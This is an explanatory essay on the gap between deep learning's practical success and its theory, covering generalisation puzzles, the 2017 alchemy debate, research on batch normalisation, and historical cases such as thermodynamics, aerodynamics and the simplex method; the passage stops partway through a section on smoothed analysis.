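# Is the gap between AI's practical success and its theory a productive research agenda?

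## What does it mean to say that nobody understands why AI works?

Deep learning is the method behind nearly every well-known AI system of the past decade, from chatbots to image generators to programs that predict the shapes of proteins. It trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their parameters to reduce errors on data. Engineers found most of what works by trial and error, and no general theory explains why it works so well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that practitioners make little use of theory when they build these systems from day to day.

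The theory gap is the difference between what AI systems demonstrably do and what any theory explains or predicts. Some researchers consider it one of the best subjects in science today. Others reply that its puzzles are artefacts, that older theory already covers them, or that the answers will not be worth the work. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing exactly what is missing, because "nobody understands why it works" combines several different complaints.

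### A network that reads digits

In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen builds a neural network in 74 lines of code to identify scanned handwritten digits. Each scan is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. The output is ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the largest number is the answer.

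The network has 30 "hidden" units, often called neurons, between its input and output. Each one has its own set of numbers, called weights, one for each pixel. It multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the results, adds another number called a bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The ten output units then do the same with the 30 results. The hidden units have 784 × 30 weights and 30 biases, and the output units have 30 × 10 weights and 10 biases, which makes 23,860 adjustable numbers in all. These are the network's parameters, though people often call them all "weights". At the start they are random, and the network does no better than guessing.

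Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ideal ones. For a picture of a 6, the ideal output is a 1 in the slot for 6 and a 0 in the other nine. Nielsen uses half the squared distance between the actual and ideal outputs, averaged over the training images. He doesn't simply count mistakes because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the count the same, which makes it impossible to tell which way to move the weight. The squared distance changes smoothly.

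Gradient descent is the rule that does the moving. Calculus supplies the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the program then shifts every parameter a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of the step. If it is small enough, each step lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. To save time, Nielsen's program estimates the slopes from ten randomly chosen images at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through the 50,000 training images therefore takes 5,000 steps, and the program makes 30 passes.

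The important test is how well the network reads images that were not used in training. Nielsen sets aside 10,000 of these as test data, written by different people from those who wrote the training digits. After one pass through the training data, the network reads 9,129 of them correctly, and at its best 9,542. Guessing from the overall darkness of the image gets 2,225. Doing well on data not used in training is called generalisation, and most of the arguments about theory are about this.

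People choose some settings before training, and these are called hyperparameters. Nielsen picked the number of hidden units, the ten images per step and a learning rate of 3.0. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) also counts the whole architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the units, as a hyperparameter. Bad choices ruin the result. With 100 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.001, the score after thirty passes is 2,142, which is worse than the darkness trick. With 30 units and a learning rate of 100, it ends at 982, which is no better than guessing. Nielsen remarks that someone seeing that last failure for the first time would have little to tell them whether the learning rate was too high or too low, there was too little data, or the architecture was hopeless.

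Even the choice of ten outputs is an example of this. Four outputs that are each on or off can encode sixteen answers, which is enough for ten digits. Nielsen ultimately justifies using ten on the grounds that it works better when you try both designs. He also offers a possible explanation, but it comes after the result.

### Nothing is secret

Although neural networks are often called black boxes, nothing in this example is hidden. The code specifies the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule. Thirty passes amount to 150,000 steps, each adjusting up to 23,860 parameters. That makes up to about 3.6 billion small adjustments, and anyone with a laptop can record every one of them. *How can we develop a first-principles understanding of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2026), a set of course notes, contrasts this situation, in which scientists wrote the governing laws themselves,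 with the study of a living cell or an economy, where they must first guess the laws from noisy and partial observations.

Much the same is true of bigger systems. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python. He writes that "everything else" in the large versions "is just efficiency". Companies keep the weights and data of their commercial models secret, but releasing them would not close the gap in understanding. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that many of GPT-4's abilities surprised the people who made it, who had full access to its weights and data.

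Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. The equations are easy to write but very hard to solve, because each parameter's next step depends on the current values of a great many others. The data is complex too. Nobody has a compact description of what makes a handwritten mark a 4, which is why people train networks to recognise one.

Lenka Zdeborová argues in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020) that a theory of deep learning must account for the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data together. The architecture matters because networks with several layers work better than shallow ones. The algorithm matters because it has to find good parameters in reasonable time. The data matters because mathematicians have shown that training even a simple network on the worst possible data takes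 a prohibitive amount of computing. Real data must therefore have some helpful structure that the worst case lacks, though nobody has said exactly what it is.

### A guarantee, a prediction, a mechanism

What would count as understanding the digit reader? Researchers give at least three answers, and they often talk past one another because of it.

Some want a proof, available before anyone looks at the test data, that a network's error on new images will be close to its error on the training images. This is the traditional aim of learning theory, the mathematical study of when and why learning from data succeeds. The computer scientist Boaz Barak explains the classical argument in *Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019). If a network is fixed in advance, the chance that its error rate on n training images differs from its true error rate by more than ε is roughly exp(−ε²n), which shrinks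 very quickly as n grows. But training uses those same images to select a network from an enormous family, so the argument has to hold for every member of the family at once. The chances of a large gap add up across the family, and if it has 2^k members, the total stays small only while k is below about ε²n. Here k is roughly the number of parameters.

For the digit reader, with 23,860 parameters and 50,000 images, that formula gives an ε of about 0.69, ignoring constants. The proof therefore allows the error rate on new images to exceed the training error by 69 percentage points. The real excess is at most 4.6 points, because the network gets only 4.58 percent of the test images wrong. Raising the number of hidden units to 100 increases the parameter count to 79,510 and ε to about 1.26, at which point the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Yet Nielsen's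 score rose to 96.59 percent with the larger network (the best of three runs; readers who tried it report a good deal of variation).

Present-day networks go much further in this direction. They are overparameterised, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. A more sophisticated way of counting does not obviously rescue the classical argument, since these networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

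Existing theory does not cover the cases people most want it to explain, but it does not contradict the experimental results either. A guarantee that does not cover a case does not rule it out, and theoretical results about worst-case data do not rule out success on handwriting. Terrence Sejnowski (2020) therefore overstates the problem when he writes, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, that according to statistics and optimisation theory these results "should not be possible".

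A second group of researchers would settle for a quantitative prediction, such as knowing in advance that a network with 100 hidden units would score about 96 percent, or that a learning rate of 100 would ruin the run. The prediction has to be right about the networks people actually train, but it needs no proof covering every possible case and may fail on a network built specially to break it. Simon and colleagues want this kind of understanding, and so does Zdeborová, whose example is the Ising model of magnetism, which leaves out nearly everything about real magnetic materials but still explains why a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. She thought the field had plenty of people proving theorems and plenty lowering test error, but too few running experiments just to find out what was going on. Some useful forecasts need hardly any theory. A scaling law, for example, is an empirical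 formula relating a model's loss to its size, data or computing power, and researchers can fit it to past models without knowing why it holds.

Neither a guarantee nor a forecast would explain *how* the network recognises a 4, which requires an account of the mechanism. Nielsen suggests that some hidden units might each detect one stroke of a 0, with the output unit for 0 adding up the evidence, but he notes that the network need not work this way. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording grant that a trained network comes with a complete description of every weight and operation. They point out that researchers still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by referring to that description. They would like an intermediate language, between raw weights and plain English, that a programmer could use to write a strong image recogniser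 directly, without training. This standard is demanding, but it is useful for distinguishing an explanation from an appealing story like the one about strokes.

Researchers also disagree about where to look for an explanation. The Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* (2020) described researchers as unsure whether to study single neurons, whole layers or statistical distributions, and whether to treat a network as an algorithm, a physical system or a signal. Simon and colleagues answer by comparing the field to the natural sciences, saying that the same network has a physics, a biology and a psychology.

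The physics concerns training, including how the loss falls and why one learning rate works and another does not. Their own programme, which they call learning mechanics, belongs here. The biology is interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a trained network. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally (the formal definition is disputed), and for circuits, which are connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The psychology studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals through its behaviour. For the digit reader, a physicist would study the loss curve, a biologist would check whether some hidden unit responds to loops, and a psychologist would ask which digits it mixes up.

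The comparison is loose, but it helps avoid the common mistake of expecting an answer at one level to settle a question at another. Even a perfect theory of the loss curve might not explain loops. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that they think their own level is too low to deal with meaning by itself, while they describe interpretability as still mostly qualitative.

### Questions from 1995

These puzzles are older than chatbots. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, whom Zdeborová quotes, set out what he thought theorists of neural networks ought to explain. His first question was "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" A network overfits when it matches its training examples, including their accidental features, so closely that it performs worse on new ones. He then asked for the *effective* number of parameters. For the larger digit reader, that would be the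 number to put into the formula if 79,510 is wrong. He also asked why backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slopes for gradient descent, does not end up in a poor local minimum, a valley in the loss where every small step leads uphill even though there are better valleys elsewhere.

A reader's comment under Barak's post adds a fourth question, about when to stop training. It also gives a shorter version of the question about minima, without Zdeborová's explanation that a "poor" minimum is one with low loss and bad test error. Under that definition, the puzzle is why training reaches a good solution when bad ones fit the training data just as well. If "poor" meant high loss instead, the puzzle would be how gradient descent fits the training data at all. Barak thinks the first puzzle is the real one, since plenty of minima generalise badly and plenty of points that are not minima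 generalise well. A learning method's tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias, and much of the modern work tries to find out what that bias is for gradient descent.

Sejnowski, who worked on neural networks in the 1980s, traces the puzzles back to that decade. Networks then rarely had more than one hidden layer and were tiny by later standards, but they already had far more parameters than statisticians thought wise. They generalised anyway, and gradient descent seldom got stuck, but nobody at the time could explain either result.

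In 2020 Zdeborová judged Breiman's questions still open. Researchers have since reformulated them more than they have answered them. Barak, replying to the comment on his post, doubted that an effective number of parameters could explain generalisation on its own, because large networks have too many parameters however one counts them. In 2026 Simon and colleagues list a recognisable version of Breiman's second question among their open problems, thirty-one years after he posed it. They ask whether training implicitly favours the simplest function that fits the data, and what "simple" would have to mean for that to be true.

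### What would make the gap productive?

A question can stay open for three decades because it is deep, or because answering it would do little good. For example, the reason the digit reader got one particular smudged 7 wrong lies somewhere in its 23,860 numbers, but finding it is probably not worth years of research. For the theory gap to be a productive research agenda, the work has to yield more than a longer list of curiosities. Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety reasons for wanting a theory, and those reasons suggest four tests.

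1. Predictions that survive experiment. A theorist should be able to name a result before the run, in terms definite enough for the run to prove it wrong. Experiments on neural networks are cheap and easy to repeat by the standards of most sciences, so there is little excuse for explanations that only ever arrive afterwards.

2. Ideas that carry over to other systems. An explanation that holds for one network on one set of images is a fact about that network. It becomes more interesting if it also holds for networks with other architectures and other data, and more interesting again if it tells biologists something about brains or statisticians something about learning in general.

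3. Better practice. Someone who has the theory should build systems differently from someone who hasn't, and get more for the same money. For Nielsen's network that would mean choosing the learning rate without first wasting runs on 0.001 and 100. For a very large model, where a single run is enormously expensive, the saving could be considerable.

4. Better judgement of risk. Lauro Langosco, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that nobody would know what GPT-5 could do "until we train it and test it". Testing after the fact finds only what the testers thought to look for. A theory would pass if it let people say beforehand which abilities or failures to expect, or at least how far to trust a test that found nothing wrong.

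## Why might unexplained success be a good place to look for new science?

Those four tests apply to results. Even before there are results, one can argue from three premises that the theory gap is a promising place to look for new science.

1. If a technique works reliably and existing theory did not predict that it would, the theory is missing something.
2. Theorists left to themselves choose simple problems, and it takes practical importance to draw them to complicated ones.
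3. Neural networks are unusually easy to measure and to run again, so a wrong idea about them should not last long.

The claims about missing theory and about measurement come from Simon and colleagues. They think new sciences often begin with an "empirical tension", something interesting that nobody can predict with existing tools, and that deep learning has one even though people built the networks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the claim about theorists during a public quarrel in 2017.

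Many effects in deep learning are not reliable. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes to the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. Nearly all of the changes had been claimed as improvements. The team trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters with each change, keeping the data and settings the same. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two changes clearly beat the unmodified version, and one of those failed in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. A theorist trying to explain why one of the other 17 worked might well have been explaining noise.

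Even a reliable effect may only show that a calculation is missing, which is much less exciting than a missing principle. Nobody can predict the exact path of a falling leaf, but physicists don't conclude that they need new laws of motion. Practical importance can also attract people who want a better product and don't care why it is better.

Researchers can easily record everything and still look at the wrong number. One change that Zhao and colleagues tested raised the loss by only 2.4 percent, yet the model's average score on twelve tests fell by 16 percentage points. Reruns also take a lot of computing time. Each of the smaller models took about 16 hours on a machine with eight AI chips, and each of the larger ones took about three days on two such machines. Commercial models are far bigger.

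### The alchemy quarrel

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received the Test of Time award at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, for an older paper on kernel machines. These are learning methods with much more mathematical theory behind them than neural networks have. Rahimi used the acceptance speech to criticise the field. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made useful discoveries too, and his complaint was that machine learning had accumulated tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a very popular way to speed up training.

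LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and, worse, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods is also a goal. He argued that in the history of technology, inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He wrote that theorists pick simple phenomena and "will not be enticed to study a complex one" before it has practical importance.

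He also thought the speech was dangerous. He said machine learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training would converge. The researchers switched to methods that came with proofs, including what he called "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the subject of the prizewinning paper. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He thought Rahimi should work on the theory himself if he disliked the state it was in.

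In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that a colleague had given him the same advice a year earlier, that the job was too big for a small group, and that his speech had been a plea for help. He then conceded a point that LeCun had expected him to defend, saying, "I don't think the problem is one of theory." He thought the problem was teaching. LeCun had good intuitions because he had run more experiments than almost anyone, but newcomers had no way to acquire them because people in the field talked about whole models instead of small building blocks. Rahimi wanted the experts to pass on their intuitions as "simple experiments, simple theorems".

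Rahimi and Recht cared more about the experiments than the theorems. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that by rigour they chiefly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". Their model was the experimental physicist, who changes one thing at a time to find out what is going on, rather than trying things until a benchmark score goes up. They asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention". They also acknowledged that one of their three examples of gradient descent's instability was a software bug, in which a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. They added that Rahimi had been nervous on stage and left out a sentence saying that batch normalisation "works amazingly well in practice".

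So both sides wanted explanations, and neither wanted invention to stop. LeCun was attacking a rule against using what you cannot explain, which nobody had proposed. His worry still has some merit, because a field can drop a good method without any rule if researchers treat it as unrespectable. The two sides disagreed about urgency. LeCun thought that theory would catch up in its own time and that impatience had already set the field back a decade. Rahimi and Recht thought that the delay wasted the time of everyone who had to rediscover what the experts knew. According to *Google AI Expert*, a news report on his follow-up work in 2018, Rahimi also thought AI had become too important to society for such slapdash development. By then, he and several colleagues were recommending that researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one by one to see which of them it needs.

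Boaz Barak discussed LeCun's car-keys analogy in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018). He agreed with LeCun about people who want their keys back, but thought that someone who wants to understand the terrain can sensibly begin where the light is good and work outwards. This qualifies LeCun's claim about theorists. Practical importance may draw them to complicated systems, but they may still do best to study a simplified version.

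Simple gradient methods reliably find good solutions to what ought to be very hard optimisation problems. Peter Bartlett, a Berkeley statistician, told the mathematics magazine Plus (2021) that "these are genuinely new phenomena the practitioners have unearthed". Rahimi and Recht had already offered a more mundane explanation in *An Addendum to Alchemy*. They pointed out that practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent can train them, so the networks that survive are the ones that suit it. An optimiser that reduces the training error faster can then do worse on new data. This is a real objection to treating the success of gradient descent as a fact of nature, but it doesn't explain what the surviving networks have in common.

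### What batch normalisation does

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique at Google. For each small batch of training examples, it takes the values that one unit produces across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Then it multiplies the result by one learned number, γ, and adds another, β:

output = γ × (input − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

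The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four images give a unit the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the earlier layers doubled all four inputs, the normalised values would stay the same. The learned γ and β let the network restore the original scale if that is useful. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of the batch's own, so its output for one image no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

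With batch normalisation, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer training steps. According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes on a later talk by Ioffe, training Google's image model on ordinary processors took a month without batch normalisation, fifteen days with it, and three days with the higher learning rates it made possible.

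They explained this by what they called internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of values inside the network as its parameters change. Every update to the early layers changes the inputs to the later layers, which must keep readjusting. In units like those in Nielsen's digit reader, which squeeze their totals into the range from 0 to 1, a shift can also push a total far to one end, where the curve is nearly flat and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Normalising should hold the inputs steady, which would prevent both problems.

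Most people accepted this sensible explanation, but faster training shows only that the technique works. To show that it works because of the steadiness, somebody had to separate the steadiness from the technique's other effects.

### Adding the instability back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) did this with the kind of simple experiment Rahimi and Recht wanted. The researchers cite the alchemy speech and thank both men for comments on a draft. They trained three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures: one plain, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched the values by a different amount at every step, making the next layer's inputs even less stable than in the plain network.

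The noisy version trained almost as well as the version without noise, and both did much better than the plain network. If steady inputs were the reason for the advantage, the noise should have removed it. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

The original story could still hold for the drift that a network's own updates cause, which is different from random jolts, so the team measured that drift too. For each layer, they computed the slope that gradient descent would follow, then updated all the earlier layers and computed it again. The difference between the two slopes measures the shift caused by the earlier layers' updates. Networks with batch normalisation often had more of this shift than plain ones. The starkest case was a 25-layer network with no curved functions, a simplified system of the kind Barak had in mind. The plain version had almost no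 shift throughout training. In the normalised version the two slopes were nearly unrelated, yet it trained far better.

In place of the old explanation, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Gradient descent takes each step as if the slope stayed the same along the way. On rough ground this fails for all but short steps, while on smooth ground the program can use a higher learning rate. When they moved along the downhill direction and checked how quickly the slope changed, the normalised network's slopes were more predictable by nearly a factor of a hundred early in training. They also proved a bound for a single normalised layer:

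squared slope with normalisation ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (squared slope without it − two terms that are never negative)

Here σ is the standard deviation across the batch, and the slopes are of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The bound falls when σ is larger than γ, and the researchers report that σ tends to be large in practice. However, the theorem compares two networks at one moment and does not establish that smoothness accounts for the whole speed-up. I find a further experiment more persuasive, in which they replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size. These variants left the layers' inputs less steady than in a plain network, but they smoothed the loss and sped up training about as well.

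Also in 2018, Jonas Kohler and colleagues argued in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* that the technique helps in a different way, by separating the length of a set of weights from its direction so that training can adjust the two independently. Both accounts could be true.

### Taking it out

A good way to check an explanation of what a part does is to remove the part and supply its supposed benefit another way. *Normalizer-Free Networks* (De, 2021) describes a Google project that did this for residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a copy of its input.

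Without normalisation, each block roughly doubles the variance of the values passing through it, so after 50 blocks the variance has grown by a factor of about a quadrillion. Dividing by √2 after each block keeps the variance constant, but very deep networks still fail to train, so exploding variance cannot be the only problem. With batch normalisation, each block adds a fixed amount of variance. By block 100, the new contribution is only about one percent of the total, and the signal passes through mostly unchanged. A network with hundreds of blocks therefore starts out behaving like a shallow one, which is much easier to train. De considers this by far the most important benefit of batch normalisation. If he is right, a simple multiplier that shrinks each block's contribution at the start of training should have the same effect. With that one change, very deep networks do train without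 normalisation.

The project identified three other benefits and found a substitute for each. First, batch normalisation tolerates higher learning rates. De connects this to the smoother loss, but notes that it matters only for large batches, because with small ones the randomness of the batch is the bottleneck. Batch normalisation also stops the average value from drifting, and its batch-to-batch randomness discourages overfitting. This randomness can do harm when the training set is enormous, and networks without batch normalisation did substantially better after training on a huge image collection. The final design reached 86.5 percent on ImageNet, the standard image classification test, which was a record for networks trained on no extra data. One version matched a leading rival's accuracy while training 8.7 times faster.

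Transformers mostly use a related method called layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance of the numbers representing a single token (a piece of a word or an image) and ignores the rest of the batch. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted these layers' outputs against their inputs in three trained models. Each token's points lie on a straight line, but the lines differ in slope, and together the points form an S-shaped curve. About 99 percent of the values fall on the curve's nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashes the few extreme ones.

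So the team replaced the normalisation layers with tanh(αx), an S-shaped function that squashes large values and computes no averages. The number α is learned. The replacement matched normalisation in language models of up to 70 billion parameters and slightly beat it in several image models. When they kept α but removed the squashing, training collapsed. This is good evidence that squashing matters and that a transformer doesn't need to compute statistics at every step. However, α ended up close to one divided by the standard deviation of the inputs, so the network had relearned part of the old calculation. The replacement did not work well in older residual networks that use batch normalisation.

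Chen, Lu and colleagues then varied the function's shape one property at a time in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025). Training failed if they moved the curve too far from zero, made it too flat in the middle or let it grow too fast. A search within those limits produced a function called Derf, which beat layer normalisation on images, speech and DNA. On image classification, Derf scored 82.8 percent and layer normalisation scored 82.3. Derf models fit their training data slightly less well than normalised ones, so their advantage comes from generalising better.

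By 2026 there was a quantitative theory of a drawback of these replacements. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) calculated how much the slopes grow as they pass backwards through an untrained transformer. With layer normalisation, block number b multiplies them by roughly 1 + c/b, where c is a constant. With a tanh-like function, the factor is roughly 1 + c/√b, which falls towards 1 more slowly as b increases. The difference compounds from block to block. If c were 1 in both cases, a hundred blocks would multiply the slopes by about 100 with normalisation and by about 15 million without it.

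Alekseev checked the full calculation against a vision transformer with 128 blocks. In the middle and deep blocks, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurements. The theory also implies that transformers without normalisation should need more careful tuning as they get deeper, and that a smaller starting α should help. Both predictions held in his training runs. Zhu and colleagues had already noticed that a smaller α made training more stable. They had also found that the best α for a language model depends on the network's width but hardly on its depth, which a theory about growth with depth does not obviously explain.

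### What the inquiry produced

Work on batch normalisation alone refuted a popular explanation, led to a record-setting design, and eventually produced a calculation close to the measurements. Some of what it taught also applies to other systems. For example, engineers can use the principle that each block should start out passing its input through almost unchanged to decide where to put layer normalisation in a transformer.

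Research on normalisation has not produced one agreed explanation of why it works. Zhu and colleagues list explanations based on steadier gradients, less sensitivity to starting values, automatic adjustment of the learning rate and a smoother loss, among others. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that normalisation limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, but still describes the reason for better generalisation as unclear. De's results suggest that looking for a single reason was a mistake, since one layer had at least four effects. Practitioners also kept using the technique. In 2025, four years after De's talk, Zhu and colleagues wrote that virtually all modern networks used normalisation of some kind.

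The International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time award in July 2025. Ioffe spent part of the award talk, recorded as SlidesLive's *Batch Normalization* (2025), on later research into why the method works. But newcomers are still learning the old explanation eight years after a simple experiment counted heavily against it, which is the failure of teaching that Rahimi had complained about. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states that layer normalisation reduces internal covariate shift, and *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a tutorial, gives the same reason for batch normalisation.

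## Has working technology led to new science before?

LeCun claimed that inventions "almost always" come before the theory that explains them. Besides the steam engine, his examples included the telescope before optics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. Simon and colleagues use the steam engine and the aeroplane to make the stronger claim that explaining a machine can teach people things that go well beyond the machine. The order of events alone doesn't establish this, because a theory could arrive late, explain only the device that prompted it, and never help anyone build a better one.

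### Steam engines and heat

The steam engine drew on science from the start. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines, filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, calls earlier work on atmospheric pressure "an indispensable prerequisite" of this design.

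Engineers lacked a theory of heat. They thought of steam as something that pushes a piston, much as water pushes a water wheel. As a result, they could not say how much work a given amount of heat could do, or whether another vapour would do more work than steam.

Early steam engine builders made design mistakes because they didn't understand how steam behaved. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), a history of the period, James Watt recommended in 1769 that the cylinder be as hot as the steam entering it, but for decades builders treated insulating the cylinder as optional. Another engineer, Arthur Woolf, believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere, and that steam at 30 pounds would expand 30 times. He greatly overestimated the expansion, and so made one cylinder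 of his two-cylinder engine far too small. When the engine failed, he looked for a leak that didn't exist.

Sadi Carnot found the answer in 1824. As Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, explains, the most work anyone can get from a quantity of heat depends only on the temperature at which it enters the engine and the temperature at which it leaves. The choice of fluid makes no difference to this limit. In modern form:

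largest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero, so an engine that takes in heat at 150 °C (423 kelvin) and discharges it at 40 °C (313 kelvin) can turn at most 26 percent of the heat into work.

Carnot thought heat was an invisible fluid, and engineers largely ignored his book. Rudolf Clausius, William Thomson and James Joule worked out the physics around 1850, some eighty years after Watt's patent. The engineer John Elder, who learned the new theory from the circle around Macquorn Rankine in Glasgow, then built a two-cylinder ship's engine that burned 25 percent less coal than an equivalent single-cylinder engine. By about 1890 the best marine engines used one and a half pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, against about five for a typical steamship in the 1860s. Not all of this improvement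 came from theory, since engineers had also been improving valves and boilers by trial and error, but they learned from it that higher temperatures were worth pursuing.

A partial understanding of theory could also mislead engineers. *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) describes some who partly understood thermodynamics, decided that the heat used to boil water was wasted, and built engines that ran on ether or ammonia instead. Others worked on burning the fuel in air inside the engine, a better idea that was already in Carnot's book. Nicolaus Otto built a very successful engine of this kind in 1876, but he thought it ran smoothly because the fuel was unevenly mixed with the air. Its real advantage came from compressing the mixture before igniting it.

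Thermodynamics applies far beyond engines, to refrigerators, chemical reactions and living cells. This is the best historical support for Simon and colleagues, though Norton qualifies it. The steam engine gave Sadi Carnot his problem, but much of his method came from older theory. His father, Lazare, had published a general theory of machines in 1783, in which the most efficient machines avoid sudden impacts and can run equally well in reverse. Sadi's most efficient engine avoids sudden jumps in temperature and can also run in reverse. Norton thinks nobody can know whether Sadi would have looked for a general theory without his father's as a model.

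### Wings

Flight is a closer parallel to deep learning, because physicists had the governing equations long before they could explain how aircraft fly. By the 1840s they had equations for how a fluid with friction moves, but they could not solve them for anything like a wing. Leaving out friction made the equations manageable but led to the absurd result, published by Jean d'Alembert in 1752, that a body moving steadily through the fluid meets no resistance.

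The Wright brothers got round the difficulty by measuring. In 1901 they tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and in December 1903 they flew. LeCun's order of events is slightly off here, because Martin Kutta had published a calculation of a wing's lift in 1902, prompted by Otto Lilienthal's gliders. Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski's work led to a simple law:

lift per metre of wing = air density × speed × circulation

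The circulation measures how strongly the air flows around the wing, over and above its general motion past it.

In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl explained why theory had gotten air resistance wrong. Air's friction is so small that it matters only in a thin layer next to the surface. Theorists can ignore friction outside this layer and use a simplified version of the full equations inside it. If the layer breaks away from the surface, resistance rises sharply.

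By the end of the First World War, Prandtl's group also had a theory of complete wings, including the extra drag that a wing of finite length produces when it generates lift. Doubling the ratio of a wing's length to its width, with the same area, speed and lift, halves that part of the drag. Designers could use this result directly, and it also helps explain why albatrosses have long, narrow wings. Useful theory arrived within about fifteen years of powered flight, much sooner than it had after the steam engine, and Prandtl got there by working out which parts of the known laws of motion he could safely ignore, without needing new ones.

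### An algorithm that should have been slow

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947 to plan the use of limited resources. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a company that makes armoires, beds and chairs, with profits in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. It can make at most 50 items a month, including no more than 20 armoires and 24 chairs. The possible plans form a solid shape with flat faces, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. The simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the profit. Starting from a plan to make nothing, it can move to 20 armoires (profit 60) and then to 20 armoires and 30 beds (profit 120), where no neighbouring corner has a higher profit.

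On real problems, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a squashed cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner. In 50 dimensions, a cube has about a quadrillion corners. Researchers soon found similar bad cases for almost every rule for choosing the next corner.

Theorists looked for an algorithm with a better guarantee, and Leonid Khachiyan provided one in 1979. Its running time was polynomial, meaning it grew no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, but in practice it was much slower than the simplex method. Users who chose between the two by their guarantees would have picked the slower one. The search was still useful, because in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced another method with a polynomial guarantee, and its descendants are sometimes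 faster than simplex.

None of this explained why simplex was fast. Researchers proved that it is fast on average over random problems, but real problems don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches:

1. An imaginary opponent chooses the worst problem possible.
2. A small random error, with standard deviation σ, changes every number in the constraints.
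3. The analyst averages the running time over these random errors.
4. The opponent gets to choose the problem for which this average is largest.

The smoothed running time is the maximum over problems x of the average of T(x + σ × noise), where T is the time taken. This is the worst case when σ is zero, and it becomes the random case when σ is so large that the noise swamps the opponent's choice of x. If the smoothed running time is small when σ is small, bad problems must be rare even near the worst ones.

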